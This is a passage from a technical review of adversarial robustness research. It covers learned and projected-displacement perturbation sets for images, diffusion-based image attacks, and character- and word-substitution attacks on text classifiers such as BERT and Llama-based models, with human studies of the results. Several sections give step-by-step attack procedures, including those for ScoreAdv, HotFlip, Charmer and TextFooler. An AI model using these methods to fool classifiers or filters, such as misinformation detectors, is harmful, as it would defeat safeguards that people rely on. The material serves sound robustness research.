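Training with gradient search was not reliably better than training on the worst random draw. On photographs of house numbers, where the test images were brighter than the labelled training images, gradient search gave 52.2% accuracy and keeping the worst random draw gave 70.9%. In a similar test on traffic signs, gradient search gave 64.8% and the worst random draw gave 50.4%. These accuracies were measured on fixed test images, so they show how useful each kind of training was but not how well the models would withstand an attack.

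Robey and colleagues also tested whether a model of light snow helps in heavy snow. They learned G from traffic signs at severity levels 0 and 2, trained the classifier on labelled images from level 0, and tested it at level 5. This classifier scored 70.7% in snow and 70.1% in haze. A standard classifier scored 60.9% and 47.5%, even though its training included labelled images from level 2.

Feeding the output of one model of variation into another covers combinations of corruptions, which separate attacks for each corruption leave out. On ImageNet pictures with both fog and altered contrast, this raised accuracy from 8.4% to 23.2%. A model of variation can also work on a new dataset, as when one that learned brightness changes from one collection of traffic signs raised accuracy on another from 47.6% to 73.0%.

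The comparison with AugMix on ImageNet-C is less convincing. Robey and colleagues report accuracies of about 1% or less for AugMix under snow, contrast and brightness. Random guessing among the 50 classes would give 2%, so something probably went wrong in those runs. In the other two tests, AugMix did better than their method under fog (29.1% vs. 24.6%) and worse under frost (29.5% vs. 36.0%).

### Limits of learned sets

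The breadth of a learned set depends on the variety of its examples. Wong and Kolter's classifier did well on three corruptions absent from the CVAE's training data, but these corruptions (Gaussian blur, spatter and a change of saturation) were chosen to match the blur, weather and digital groups in that data. Nothing in the method would make a set learned from lighting changes include snow. The number of examples matters less than their variety. In a test with rotated, shifted and resized digits, one changed copy of each digit gave about as close an approximation as an unlimited supply of copies.

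If the generator produces faulty images, those also count as allowed changes. Wong and Kolter measured how far the images in the set can get from a given real corruption. On CIFAR-10, the largest squared error that their search found averaged 0.17, while the best match in the set had an error of about 0.005. Much of this gap may come from other valid corruptions, since foggy and blurred images have very different pixel values. The error alone doesn't distinguish a valid corruption from a generator fault, so someone would have to look at the images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which restates the model-based approach, likewise says that using it in other fields depends on accurate models of how the data vary.

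The same latent distance can correspond to different amounts of visible change. In the CIFAR-10 set, where all corruptions were at the highest severity level, a budget of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. The budget therefore mainly selects types of corruption instead of limiting their strength. The scale also changes from one CVAE to another. Wong and Kolter's rule for choosing the budget gave 17, 25 and 21 for the same lighting data at three image resolutions. Two studies reporting robust accuracy at a budget of 10 may therefore have tested very different changes.

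Both teams also trained on corruptions that they later used for testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich had asked developers not to do this, and Wong and Kolter acknowledge that their experiment departs from the dataset's original purpose. Robey and colleagues kept the object classes separate, but their model of variation still learned snow from ImageNet-C's snow images. The comparisons with AugMix and pixel-norm training, which don't use these corruptions, are therefore weak evidence of which method would handle an unfamiliar corruption better. Wong and Kolter themselves call their advantage over such methods unsurprising. Their comparison with direct training on corrupted images is fairer, because both models had the same information.

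### Attacks with diffusion models

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture remains. They learn from large collections of photographs, so an attacker can use one to look for a misclassified image that still resembles a photograph. *ScoreAdv* (2025) steers the process at every step:

1. The diffusion model produces a slightly less noisy image.
2. The attack changes this image along the gradient of the target classifier, towards a chosen wrong label.
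3. It mixes the result with a noisy version of a reference picture.
4. It passes the mixture to the next step, until no noise is left.

Other attacks start from an existing photograph. DiffAttack changes the photograph's latent representation and uses the diffusion model's attention maps to preserve the layout. ACA also searches latent representations, but uses an approximate gradient so that it doesn't have to backpropagate through the whole denoising process. AdvPP samples images from the product of two probability distributions, one that gives high probability to images the classifier gets wrong and one that gives high probability to images with the same content as the original.

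These attacks take a lot of computation because they run a large generator repeatedly for every image. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) timed several attacks on 100 images and found the diffusion-based ones the slowest. The paper's own attack, which searches the latent space of a simpler autoencoder, was also slow because it decodes an image at each update. An attacker without access to gradients also needs many queries. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) allows up to 60 or 120 queries to the target model at each step where the attack is active.

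*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), whose participants also noticed recolouring attacks, measured how often three diffusion attacks succeeded and how real their images looked. Each attack tried to alter 2,966 photographs to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each attack, 50 participants rated real and altered images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

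| Attack | Success (%) | Rating, altered images | Rating, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 |

*Results from Fazlija and colleagues.*

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the two average ratings differed by no more than 0.2. The smallest gap, for AdvPP, was 1.11, and AdvPP rarely fooled the classifier. The participants had practised spotting altered pictures, so they were probably more suspicious than ordinary viewers. The robust target may also have forced the attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary classifier would. Still, the gaps are far too large to support the claim that these images pass as untouched photographs.

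Automatic quality scores would have given a different ranking. In *Score-based Black-box Attack*, DiffAttack's images have an average LPIPS distance of 0.143 from the originals and ACA's have 0.386, yet Fazlija and colleagues' participants found ACA's images more convincing. The two papers may have used different images and settings, but even within Fazlija and colleagues' own data, the best of 15 scores that compare an image with its original rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings.

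Fazlija and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example requires the altered image to keep its label, but their participants rated only how real each image looked and did not name the object. The user study in *Latent Transfer Attack* likewise asked eight people whether images were original or modified. Checking the label matters most for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form. Some of these images may no longer show the original object, in which case the classifier's changed prediction would not be an error. Without labels from people, ACA's 42.8% is only an upper limit on how often it produced an adversarial example.

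## Projected displacement: measuring change towards other classes

Muthukumar and colleagues built a measure called projected displacement (PD) that uses the class labels already in a training set. It needs no altered images, generator or human similarity ratings. PD treats a change as large if it moves a picture towards training pictures of another class, and as small if it moves the picture in some other direction.

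A pixel norm gives a change the same size whichever picture it alters. Weighting some pixels more than others makes the size depend on the direction of the change, but the weights are the same for every picture. Under projected displacement (PD), the size depends on both the direction and the picture. For instance, the bar that turns a handwritten 1 into a 7 makes little difference to a picture that already shows a 7.

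### The exact measure and its guarantee

A direction u is a change with an ℓ2 length of 1. It is unsafe for a picture x if moving far enough along it, within the valid range of pixel values, leads to a picture with a different true label. Let g\*(x, u) be the distance from x along u to the point where the label first changes. The exact measure is

d\*(x, δ) = the largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of max(0, δ · u) / g\*(x, u).

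The product δ · u is the distance that the change δ covers in direction u. Dividing it by g\* gives the fraction of the distance to the label boundary that δ covers.

Muthukumar and colleagues proved that no change with a score of 1 or less alters the true label. If a change of length t alters the label, its direction is unsafe and it has crossed the boundary, so t is greater than g\* and the score is greater than 1. A classifier that always gives the true label therefore has perfect robust accuracy at a budget of 1. A small pixel norm doesn't guarantee that the true label stays the same, as Goodfellow showed with a 7 and a 9 that are close together.

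However, the guarantee is almost circular, because calculating g\* requires knowing where the true label changes, which is what the classifier is supposed to learn.

The guarantee also works in only one direction, because a change that preserves the label can score above 1. Suppose x is at the origin and the only pictures with another label fill a disc of radius 0.5 around (0, 2). Moving straight up reaches the disc at a height of 1.5, so a budget of 1 excludes every point above that height. The point (10, 2) is far from the disc and has the same label as x, but its height is 2, so it scores at least 2/1.5, or about 1.33.

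### An estimate from training pictures

In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training data:

1. For each class, pick k representative pictures. The first is random, and each later pick is the one least similar to those already chosen, judged by the angle between their lists of pixel values.
2. Draw a direction u from x to every representative x̃ of another class.
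3. Estimate the distance to the label boundary as g = β · ‖x̃ − x‖₂, with β = 1/2.

The score is then

d(x, δ) = the largest value, over all these representatives, of max(0, δ · u) / (β · ‖x̃ − x‖₂).

With β = 1, a budget of 1 could let an attacker replace x with x̃. Setting β to 1/2 assumes that the label changes halfway between the two pictures, which is only a rule of thumb.

Suppose x is at the origin and the representatives of other classes are at (4, 0) and (0, 2). The estimated boundaries are at distances 2 and 1.

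| Change | Share of the way towards (4, 0) | Share of the way towards (0, 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−100, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three changes have the same length but different scores.

The guarantee doesn't hold for this estimate. If there are also pictures of another class around (−3, 0) and none of them is a representative, the change (−3, 0) alters the label but scores 0. More representatives make such gaps less likely. Muthukumar and colleagues recommend increasing k at least until every change from a training picture to one of another class scores above 1. They report that 20 representatives per class were enough on ImageNet, and they used 50.

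Even then, robustness can require two different labels for the same picture, as it does with Goodfellow's 7 and 9 under ℓ2. If replacing either of two pictures from different classes with the other scores 1.2, the picture halfway between them scores only 0.6 from each, so it lies within a budget of 1 of both.

### Half-spaces and projection

Each representative adds one limit, δ · u ≤ ε · g, which confines the change to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. In the example with a budget of 1, the first coordinate of the change may not exceed 2 and the second may not exceed 1. Half-spaces and their intersections are convex, so the projection is unique. Sets based on LPIPS or DreamSim, the distance fitted to human judgements of whole images, don't have this property.

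The quickest projection shrinks the change until its score equals the budget. The change (3, 2) scores 2, so halving it to (1.5, 1) brings it within a budget of 1. This takes only one calculation of the score, although the nearest allowed change is (2, 1). Shrinking also never pushes a change outside a pixel-norm budget or the valid range of pixel values.

Muthukumar and colleagues also give an iterative method. It finds the boundary that the change exceeds by the most, moves straight back to it, and repeats. The result isn't always an exact projection, although they describe it as one. Suppose the representatives are at (0, 2) and (1.6, 1.2), both 2 from the origin. The method moves the change (1, 3) first to (1, 1) and then to (0.68, 0.76), where it stops. That point is 2.26 from (1, 3), but the nearest allowed change, (0.5, 1), is only 2.06 away. Dykstra's algorithm, a standard method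 that tracks earlier corrections, would converge to the nearest point.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so with 50 representatives per class, each picture has 49,950 half-spaces, one for each representative of the other 999 classes. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so scoring one change takes about 7.5 billion multiplications, almost twice as many as ResNet-50 needs to classify the photograph. At one byte per value, the representatives take up about 7.5 gigabytes, which is manageable on a large graphics processor, especially as all the pictures in a batch can share them. The iterative projection has to check the half-spaces in every round, so Muthukumar and colleagues use shrinking when time or computing power is limited.

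### Voronoi cells and nearest neighbours

With β = 1/2 and a budget of 1, each flat boundary lies halfway between x and a representative. The perturbation set therefore contains every image that is at least as close to x, in ℓ2 distance, as to any representative of another class. This set closely resembles a Voronoi cell, the region closer to one training example than to any other.

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) had already replaced pixel-norm budgets with Voronoi cells. The paper assumes that the images of each class lie on a thin sheet in a space with many more dimensions. Small balls around the training examples miss most of the space near the sheet, but Voronoi cells extend far out from it.

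They compared ball-based training with a nearest neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. For two parallel flat sheets, one per class, they proved that training that only guarantees correct labels inside the balls can need more examples than the nearest neighbour classifier, by a factor that grows at least as fast as 2^(m/2), where m is the number of dimensions of each sheet. For m = 20, this factor is about 1,000. This supports letting the perturbation set extend far in safe directions. In their experiments, training with Voronoi cells significantly improved on earlier results for MNIST and was competitive on CIFAR-10.

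Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, combined the cells with an ordinary distance budget for testing. No training picture can then be an allowed change of another, so a large budget no longer forces a model to misclassify some of them. They also proved that, as the budget grows without limit, the nearest neighbour classifier has the highest possible robust accuracy on the training data. Any other classifier that matches it must give the same answers everywhere except on the cell boundaries.

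The same reasoning applies to PD. If every training picture were a representative, a model could reach perfect robust accuracy on them at a budget of 1 only by agreeing with the nearest neighbour classifier, apart from ties. But pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, so that classifier mislabels many new photographs, and the model would too. Muthukumar and colleagues objected to pixel norms because perfect robustness under them might not be desirable, but their own estimate has the same problem.

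### Tests on ImageNet corruptions

Muthukumar and colleagues compared PD with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and DreamSim on 30 kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. They applied each at five severity levels to 5,000 photographs and assumed that none of the corruptions changed the labels. For label-changing edits, they replaced a photograph with one from another class. A good measure should score these replacements higher than the corruptions.

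Under ℓ∞, many corruptions were as large as a replacement. PD and DreamSim separated corruptions from replacements much better, and a limit on either measure could exclude the replacements but keep most corruptions. The limits were 1 for PD and 0.25 for DreamSim, about half the average score of a replacement.

| Average PD score | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
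| Noise | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Blur | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Compression | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Occlusion | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Digital | 0.41 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.66 | 2.02 |
| Weather | 0.89 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.91 | 2.30 |

Weather corruptions exceed the limit on average from level 2, and digital ones, which include brightness and contrast, from level 3. At level 5, both score about as high as replacing the photograph with a picture of something else. Muthukumar and colleagues explain that these corruptions tend to remove most of the information in the picture at high severity. This is plausible for thick fog but less so for brightness, as their scores for a photograph of a lionfish show:

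| Change to the lionfish, level 5 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 (rescaled) | DreamSim | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement from another class | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 3.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Contrast | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 1.87 |
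| Snow | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 2.53 |

PD does better than DreamSim on noise, which DreamSim places outside its limit. But PD excludes the brightened picture, while DreamSim includes it.

Individual photographs can also fail in ways the averages don't show. In the conference version of the paper, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025), the rose hip scores 0.82 with noise, 0.38 with altered saturation and 1.30 with blur. The blurred image is over the limit even though the fruit is still recognisable.

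### Why fog and brightness score high

With β = 1/2, the score against a single representative is 2 · δ · (x̃ − x) / ‖x̃ − x‖², or zero if that is negative. Replacing x with any other picture involves removing x, so a change that partly erases x, such as fog or low contrast, moves the image towards many representatives at once.

If x and x̃ have the same average brightness and contrast but are otherwise unrelated, turning x into a uniform grey square scores exactly 1 against x̃. If x̃ has only a quarter of the pixel variance of x, the score is 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6. Because PD takes the highest score over all representatives, it will usually exclude the grey square, which is an advantage over a large ℓ∞ budget.

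Brightening a photograph moves it towards bright pictures of every other class. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, a representative is brighter than x by 0.4 on average, and the mean squared difference between them is 0.2. Adding 0.3 to every pixel value of x gives a score of 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 1.2, although the brightened image looks no more like the object in the representative.

Random noise has almost no component in any fixed direction. If x differs from each representative by at least 0.2 per value (root mean square), noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would typically score about 0.03, even against the best-aligned of 50,000 representatives. The lionfish's much higher noise score of 0.51 probably comes mostly from clipping pixel values to the valid range. Clipping brightens the darkest areas and darkens the brightest, which lowers contrast.

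### Label changes with low scores

An attacker can change a label with a much smaller edit than replacing the whole photograph, so whole-photograph replacement is an easy test. The PD score can't exceed twice the ℓ2 size of the change divided by the distance to the closest representative. Suppose someone repaints a bird that covers 2% of the picture as another species, and the edit changes each of the bird's pixel values by about as much as the whole picture differs, per value, from the closest representative. The score is then at most 2 × √0.02, or 0.28. An edit of this strength would have to cover at least a quarter of the picture for the score to reach 1.

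Muthukumar and colleagues propose a variant that counts only changes to the object, which it outlines using Segment Anything, a model that separates objects from their backgrounds. In one example, the score of a corrupted background falls from 1.4 to 0, and the score of a corrupted object rises from 0.68 to 1.78. But this variant still divides by the distance between the whole pictures, so the limit of 0.28 for the small bird still applies. Another variant gives more weight to changes towards similar classes. For a picture of an English foxhound, a change towards an Irish wolfhound counts for more than an equal change towards a fire engine. This variant could catch more repainted birds, provided the edit points towards one of the representatives.

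An attacker can also avoid the sampled directions. Images have 150,528 dimensions, and the 49,950 directions leave at least 100,578 in which every change scores 0. Only the valid range of pixel values limits the size of these changes, so some could make the object unrecognisable while the test still expects the original label, though many may be fine-grained patterns that don't alter the label.

Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that PD isn't designed to detect pictures unlike those in the dataset, or to rank label-preserving changes by how similar they look. They therefore don't consider it a replacement for perceptual distances. Adding a distance budget, as Kim and colleagues did, would exclude the largest changes, but someone would again have to choose the budget's size.

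### Robust accuracy of leading models

A PD budget of 1 also allows a lot of optimised noise. If x differs from its closest representative by 0.2 per value (root mean square), the set contains every change of up to 0.1 per value, or about 25 levels out of 255. The best RobustBench model that Muthukumar and colleagues tested classified only 25% of ImageNet pictures correctly when each value could change by 16 levels. Its robust accuracy at a PD budget of 1 would probably be lower.

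Their test used much smaller changes, with a budget of 16/255 (about 0.063) in both ℓ∞ and PD. This PD budget is one-sixteenth of the one in their theorem and about half the score of the compressed lionfish. They ran the standard AutoAttack ensemble under ℓ∞, then projected its results into the PD set.

| Model | Accuracy under ℓ∞ (%) | Accuracy under ℓ∞ and PD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25 | 32 |
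| Swin-B | 12 | 21 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10 | 19 |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9 | 19 |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5 | 13 |
| XCiT-L12 | 4 | 17 |

Every change in the combined set is also in the ℓ∞ set, so true robust accuracy couldn't have fallen, whichever changes PD removed. But Muthukumar and colleagues took the higher accuracies as a sign that PD had removed changes that alter the label. The two variants gave results within one percentage point of ordinary PD, which surprised them.

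The attack was also weak because AutoAttack didn't account for the PD limit during its search. Projecting a successful attack into the allowed set afterwards can undo the error, even if another change within that set would have fooled the model. XCiT-L12's large gain may therefore mean that its adversarial examples were easily undone, not that the model is robust under PD. The researchers note that attacks adapted to PD would often give lower and more accurate estimates of robustness, and invite others to develop them. Such an attack could, for example, shrink the change to fit the PD budget after every gradient step. Testing robustness to the strong blur and noise that PD was meant to include would also require a much larger ℓ∞ budget, or no ℓ∞ limit at all.

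## Text: edit counts, word substitution and similarity of meaning

Text is discrete, so PGD can't change a word by a small step the way it can brighten a pixel by one level. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. But a step along that gradient usually produces numbers that don't match any word or fragment.

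Counting edits is also a poor guide to how much the meaning changes, as four altered versions of "The film was not good" show:

| Altered sentence | Character edits | Words replaced | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was now good | 1 | 1 | Reversed |
| The film was nto good | 2 | 1 | Kept |
| The movie was not good | 5 | 1 | Kept |
| That movie was pretty poor | 14 | 4 | Kept |

Edit counts don't reliably measure changes in meaning, because a small edit can reverse a text's meaning and a large one can preserve it. Pixel norms have a similar problem, but a researcher can lower the limit on pixel changes until label changes become rare. The limit for text can't go below one edit, which can be enough to change the label.

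### Character edits

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. "Hello" is one edit from "Helo" and "Hallo", and two from "Haloo". Most typing errors have a small edit distance, although swapping two letters counts as two edits. The measure also works well for look-alike characters, such as "ca||" for "call", an example from *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023).

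A text of 100 characters with an alphabet of 30 has at most 6,231 versions within one edit, so an attacker can try them all. Within two edits there are up to about 39 million, so attackers usually build up a change one edit at a time.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the gradient of the loss to choose between edits instead of stepping along it. The target model represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. Replacing "d" with "P" moves the 1, so the predicted change in the loss is the gradient entry for "P" minus the entry for "d". If these are 1.7 and 0.2, the loss should rise by about 1.5. One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible replacement. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a character is a larger change.

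To combine several edits, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the b most promising texts after each edit. With b = 10 and five edits, this takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Testing every replacement by running the model would take about 700,000 forward passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

HotFlip changed an average of 4.18% of the characters to fool a classifier of news topics. In one case, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the label of an article about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech". In a test on 600 news items, half of them attacked, people's median accuracy fell only from 87.49% on the clean items to 85.71% on the attacked ones. HotFlip rejected any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary, such as "not" to "now", which probably helped readers.

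*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Charmer, an attack that needs no gradients. Charmer puts a space at each position to find where the model is most sensitive, tries every character at the most sensitive positions, and keeps the edit with the highest loss. It repeats this until the model makes an error. Against BERT, a language model from 2018 that developers often adapt for classification, Charmer succeeded on 98.51% of news items with an average of 3.68 edits. The paper also reports success rates above 95% against classifiers built on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two chat models from 2023.

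One defence that uses a spelling corrector held the Charmer attack to a success rate of 0.96%. But the defence relied on strict assumptions about the attacker, and dropping one of them raised the rate to 98.09%. Existing defences of this kind assume, for example, that the attacker does not add or delete spaces.

Proofs of robustness cover far fewer texts. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) limits how much each edit can change a classifier's output, so a single pass gives a certificate. On the same collection of news items, verified accuracy was 38.80% at one edit and 13.93% at two.

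### Replacing words with near-synonyms

Other attacks replace words with correctly spelled ones, and the size of the change is the number or share of words replaced. These substitutions include choices a writer might make, such as "movie" instead of "film". If each of W words has T possible replacements, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts. A 20-word review with ten possible replacements for each word has about 7 × 10²⁰ altered versions.

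TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, searches this set by ranking the words:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls.
2. Take the most important word, skipping common function words such as "the".
3. List up to 50 words with similar embeddings, and keep those with the same part of speech.
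4. Reject any replacement that makes the whole sentence too different, according to a separate network.
5. If a remaining candidate changes the model's answer, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stop. Otherwise, choose the one that lowers confidence most and move on to the next word.

On short movie reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing 16.7% of the words. It queried the model an average of 166 times per review, and 1,134 times for reviews about ten times as long.

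*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods on the same sets of allowed word replacements. The sets, each with its own filters, came from neighbouring word embeddings and from two dictionaries of related words, WordNet and HowNet.

| Search method | Queries, WordNet | Success, embeddings (%) | Success, WordNet (%) | Success, HowNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
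| Words in random order | 118 | 29.9 | 53.9 | 72.3 |
| Words ranked by gradient | 94 | 33.2 | 53.7 | 77.6 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 238 | 33.7 | 54.3 | 91.9 |
| Greedy, trying all words each round | 1,480 | 39.5 | 63.2 | 93.2 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 9,674 | 42.7 | 67.3 | 95.6 |
| Genetic algorithm | 8,257 | 37.6 | 62.1 | 89.3 |
| Particle swarm | 28,971 | 47.2 | 74.9 | 96.6 |

*Attacks on BERT with Yelp reviews, from Yoo and colleagues. The last two methods maintain a population of 60 altered texts and combine the better ones.*

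With WordNet, switching from deletion ranking to particle swarm search raises the success rate by about 21 percentage points but takes roughly 120 times as many queries. Changing the set of allowed replacements has a larger effect, raising deletion ranking's success rate from 33.7% to 91.9% of reviews. A high success rate may therefore only mean that an attack allows looser synonyms.

### Sentence embeddings and fluency

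A faithful paraphrase can replace almost every word, so counting the changed words measures it as a large change. Sentence embeddings are meant to avoid this. A network called a sentence encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar the sentences are in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. Ideally, all paraphrases of a sentence would score close to 1 when compared with it.

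Most attacks use this score only to filter word replacements, as TextFooler does in step 4, because there is no simple way to turn a point in the embedding space back into a sentence. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) instead searches the continuous space of a generative model, which can turn each point into text. According to Jin and colleagues, later researchers found that such generators were hard to use with text and that the meaning shifted.

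In TextFooler's classification results, the encoder's similarity score fell almost linearly as the share of replaced words rose (r² = 0.94). This suggests that the score mostly reflected how many words were replaced, although Jin and colleagues concluded that both measures were useful. A search can also exploit the encoder's errors, as attacks on LPIPS exploit its errors on images.

Fluency measures how probable a text is under a language model. The usual score is perplexity, where a lower value means more fluent text. If the model gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A limit on perplexity can exclude clumsy wording, but it doesn't compare the text with the original. For example, "The film was now good" is fluent enough to pass even if the original was "The film was not good".

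Attacks that choose words for fluency often change the meaning. Many hide a word and use a language model to fill the gap, but both "good" and "bad" fit after "The film was". *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler, but notes that some of its replacements are not synonyms. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that replaces words in this way and also deletes some. In a human evaluation of its altered fact-checking texts, 7% kept their meaning, 63% had a different meaning and 30% made no sense.

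### Tightening the limits until readers agree

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) measured how much attack success depends on such errors for TextFooler and the genetic attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). The papers introducing the two attacks had reported human studies that supported their altered texts. In TextFooler's study, two judges labelled each text, and labels for original and altered movie reviews agreed 92% of the time.

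Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each attack and dataset and collected ten answers per example on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They avoided asking how "similar" the texts were, because people tend to call sentences similar when most of the words match. An attack needed an average of 4 to pass, but TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

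The researchers then tightened TextFooler's limits. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether swapping them would preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between word embeddings. (Jin and colleagues give the original limit as 0.7, while Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5.) They then generated examples at five sentence-similarity limits from 0.95 to 0.99, had people rate them, and chose 0.98. They also added a grammar checker.

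| | Long movie reviews (IMDB) | Yelp reviews | Short movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved, original limits (1–5) | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning preserved, tighter limits (1–5) | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success, original limits (%) | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 |
| Attack success, tighter limits (%) | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 |

*TextFooler against BERT, from Morris and colleagues.*

Under the tighter limits, the attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. For the short reviews, removing only the word limit raised success from 10.6% to 52.9%, removing only the sentence limit raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%. The genetic algorithm, a better search method, didn't make up the loss. It succeeded on 12.0% of short reviews under the tighter limits but needed about 4,432 queries per review instead of 27.

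HotFlip had shown a similar pattern earlier. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted it to replace one or two words under strict similarity rules, but could then fool a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the sentences the classifier had originally got right.

Morris and colleagues concluded that language models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But the tighter limits also exclude good paraphrases that score below 0.98, and the search never rewrites a whole sentence, so a better attack might succeed more often.

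### Readers' labels and suspicions

Preserving a text's meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving its label, because a review can lose a detail and still be positive. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) tested directly whether altered texts keep their labels, using 378 participants and nine word-replacement attacks. The texts were English reviews of up to 50 words, and every altered version had fooled a sentiment classifier. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered texts as positive or negative and said whether a computer had changed each one. Participants later compared other altered texts with their originals.

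| Attack | Readers gave the original label (%) | Readers suspected alteration (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 1.7 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 1.99 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 | 2.58 |
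| Unaltered texts | 88.8 | 21.4 | – |

*Results from Dyrmishi and colleagues.*

BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack use a language model to fill gaps in a text. Readers did little better than guessing when they labelled texts altered by BAE and CLARE, so many of the texts counted as successful attacks were not adversarial examples. Across all nine attacks, readers gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts. The other 28.1% overstates how often the attacks changed readers' labels, because readers also disagreed with the dataset on 11.2% of unaltered texts.

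For TextFooler, the share of original labels did not differ significantly from the share for unaltered texts. Most of its altered reviews therefore still count as adversarial examples, even though Morris and colleagues' raters did not agree that such edits preserved the meaning. Requiring the attack to preserve meaning and grammar cut its success rate from 86.6% to 10.6%, and requiring it to preserve only the sentiment would probably reduce the rate much less. Which figure matters depends on the attacker. Someone spreading false news needs readers to understand and believe the text, while someone uploading a pirated document may not care if readers notice odd wording.

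The number of replaced words did not predict whether readers still gave a text its original label, but texts with more replacements looked more suspicious and less clear. Capping the number of replacements can therefore limit how strange a text looks, though these results give no reason to expect it to preserve the label.

Human readers were still needed, because participants said that 40.6% of altered texts contained new grammatical errors, while a grammar checker found errors of any kind in only 17.7%. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge. In four tests of HQA-Attack, an older method that uses only the target model's labels, 62% to 93% of the altered texts passed GPT-4o's check for label consistency, but only 13% to 50% passed its check for fluency. Attacks that work with few queries still appear to produce a lot of awkward text.

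### Typing errors and recent language models

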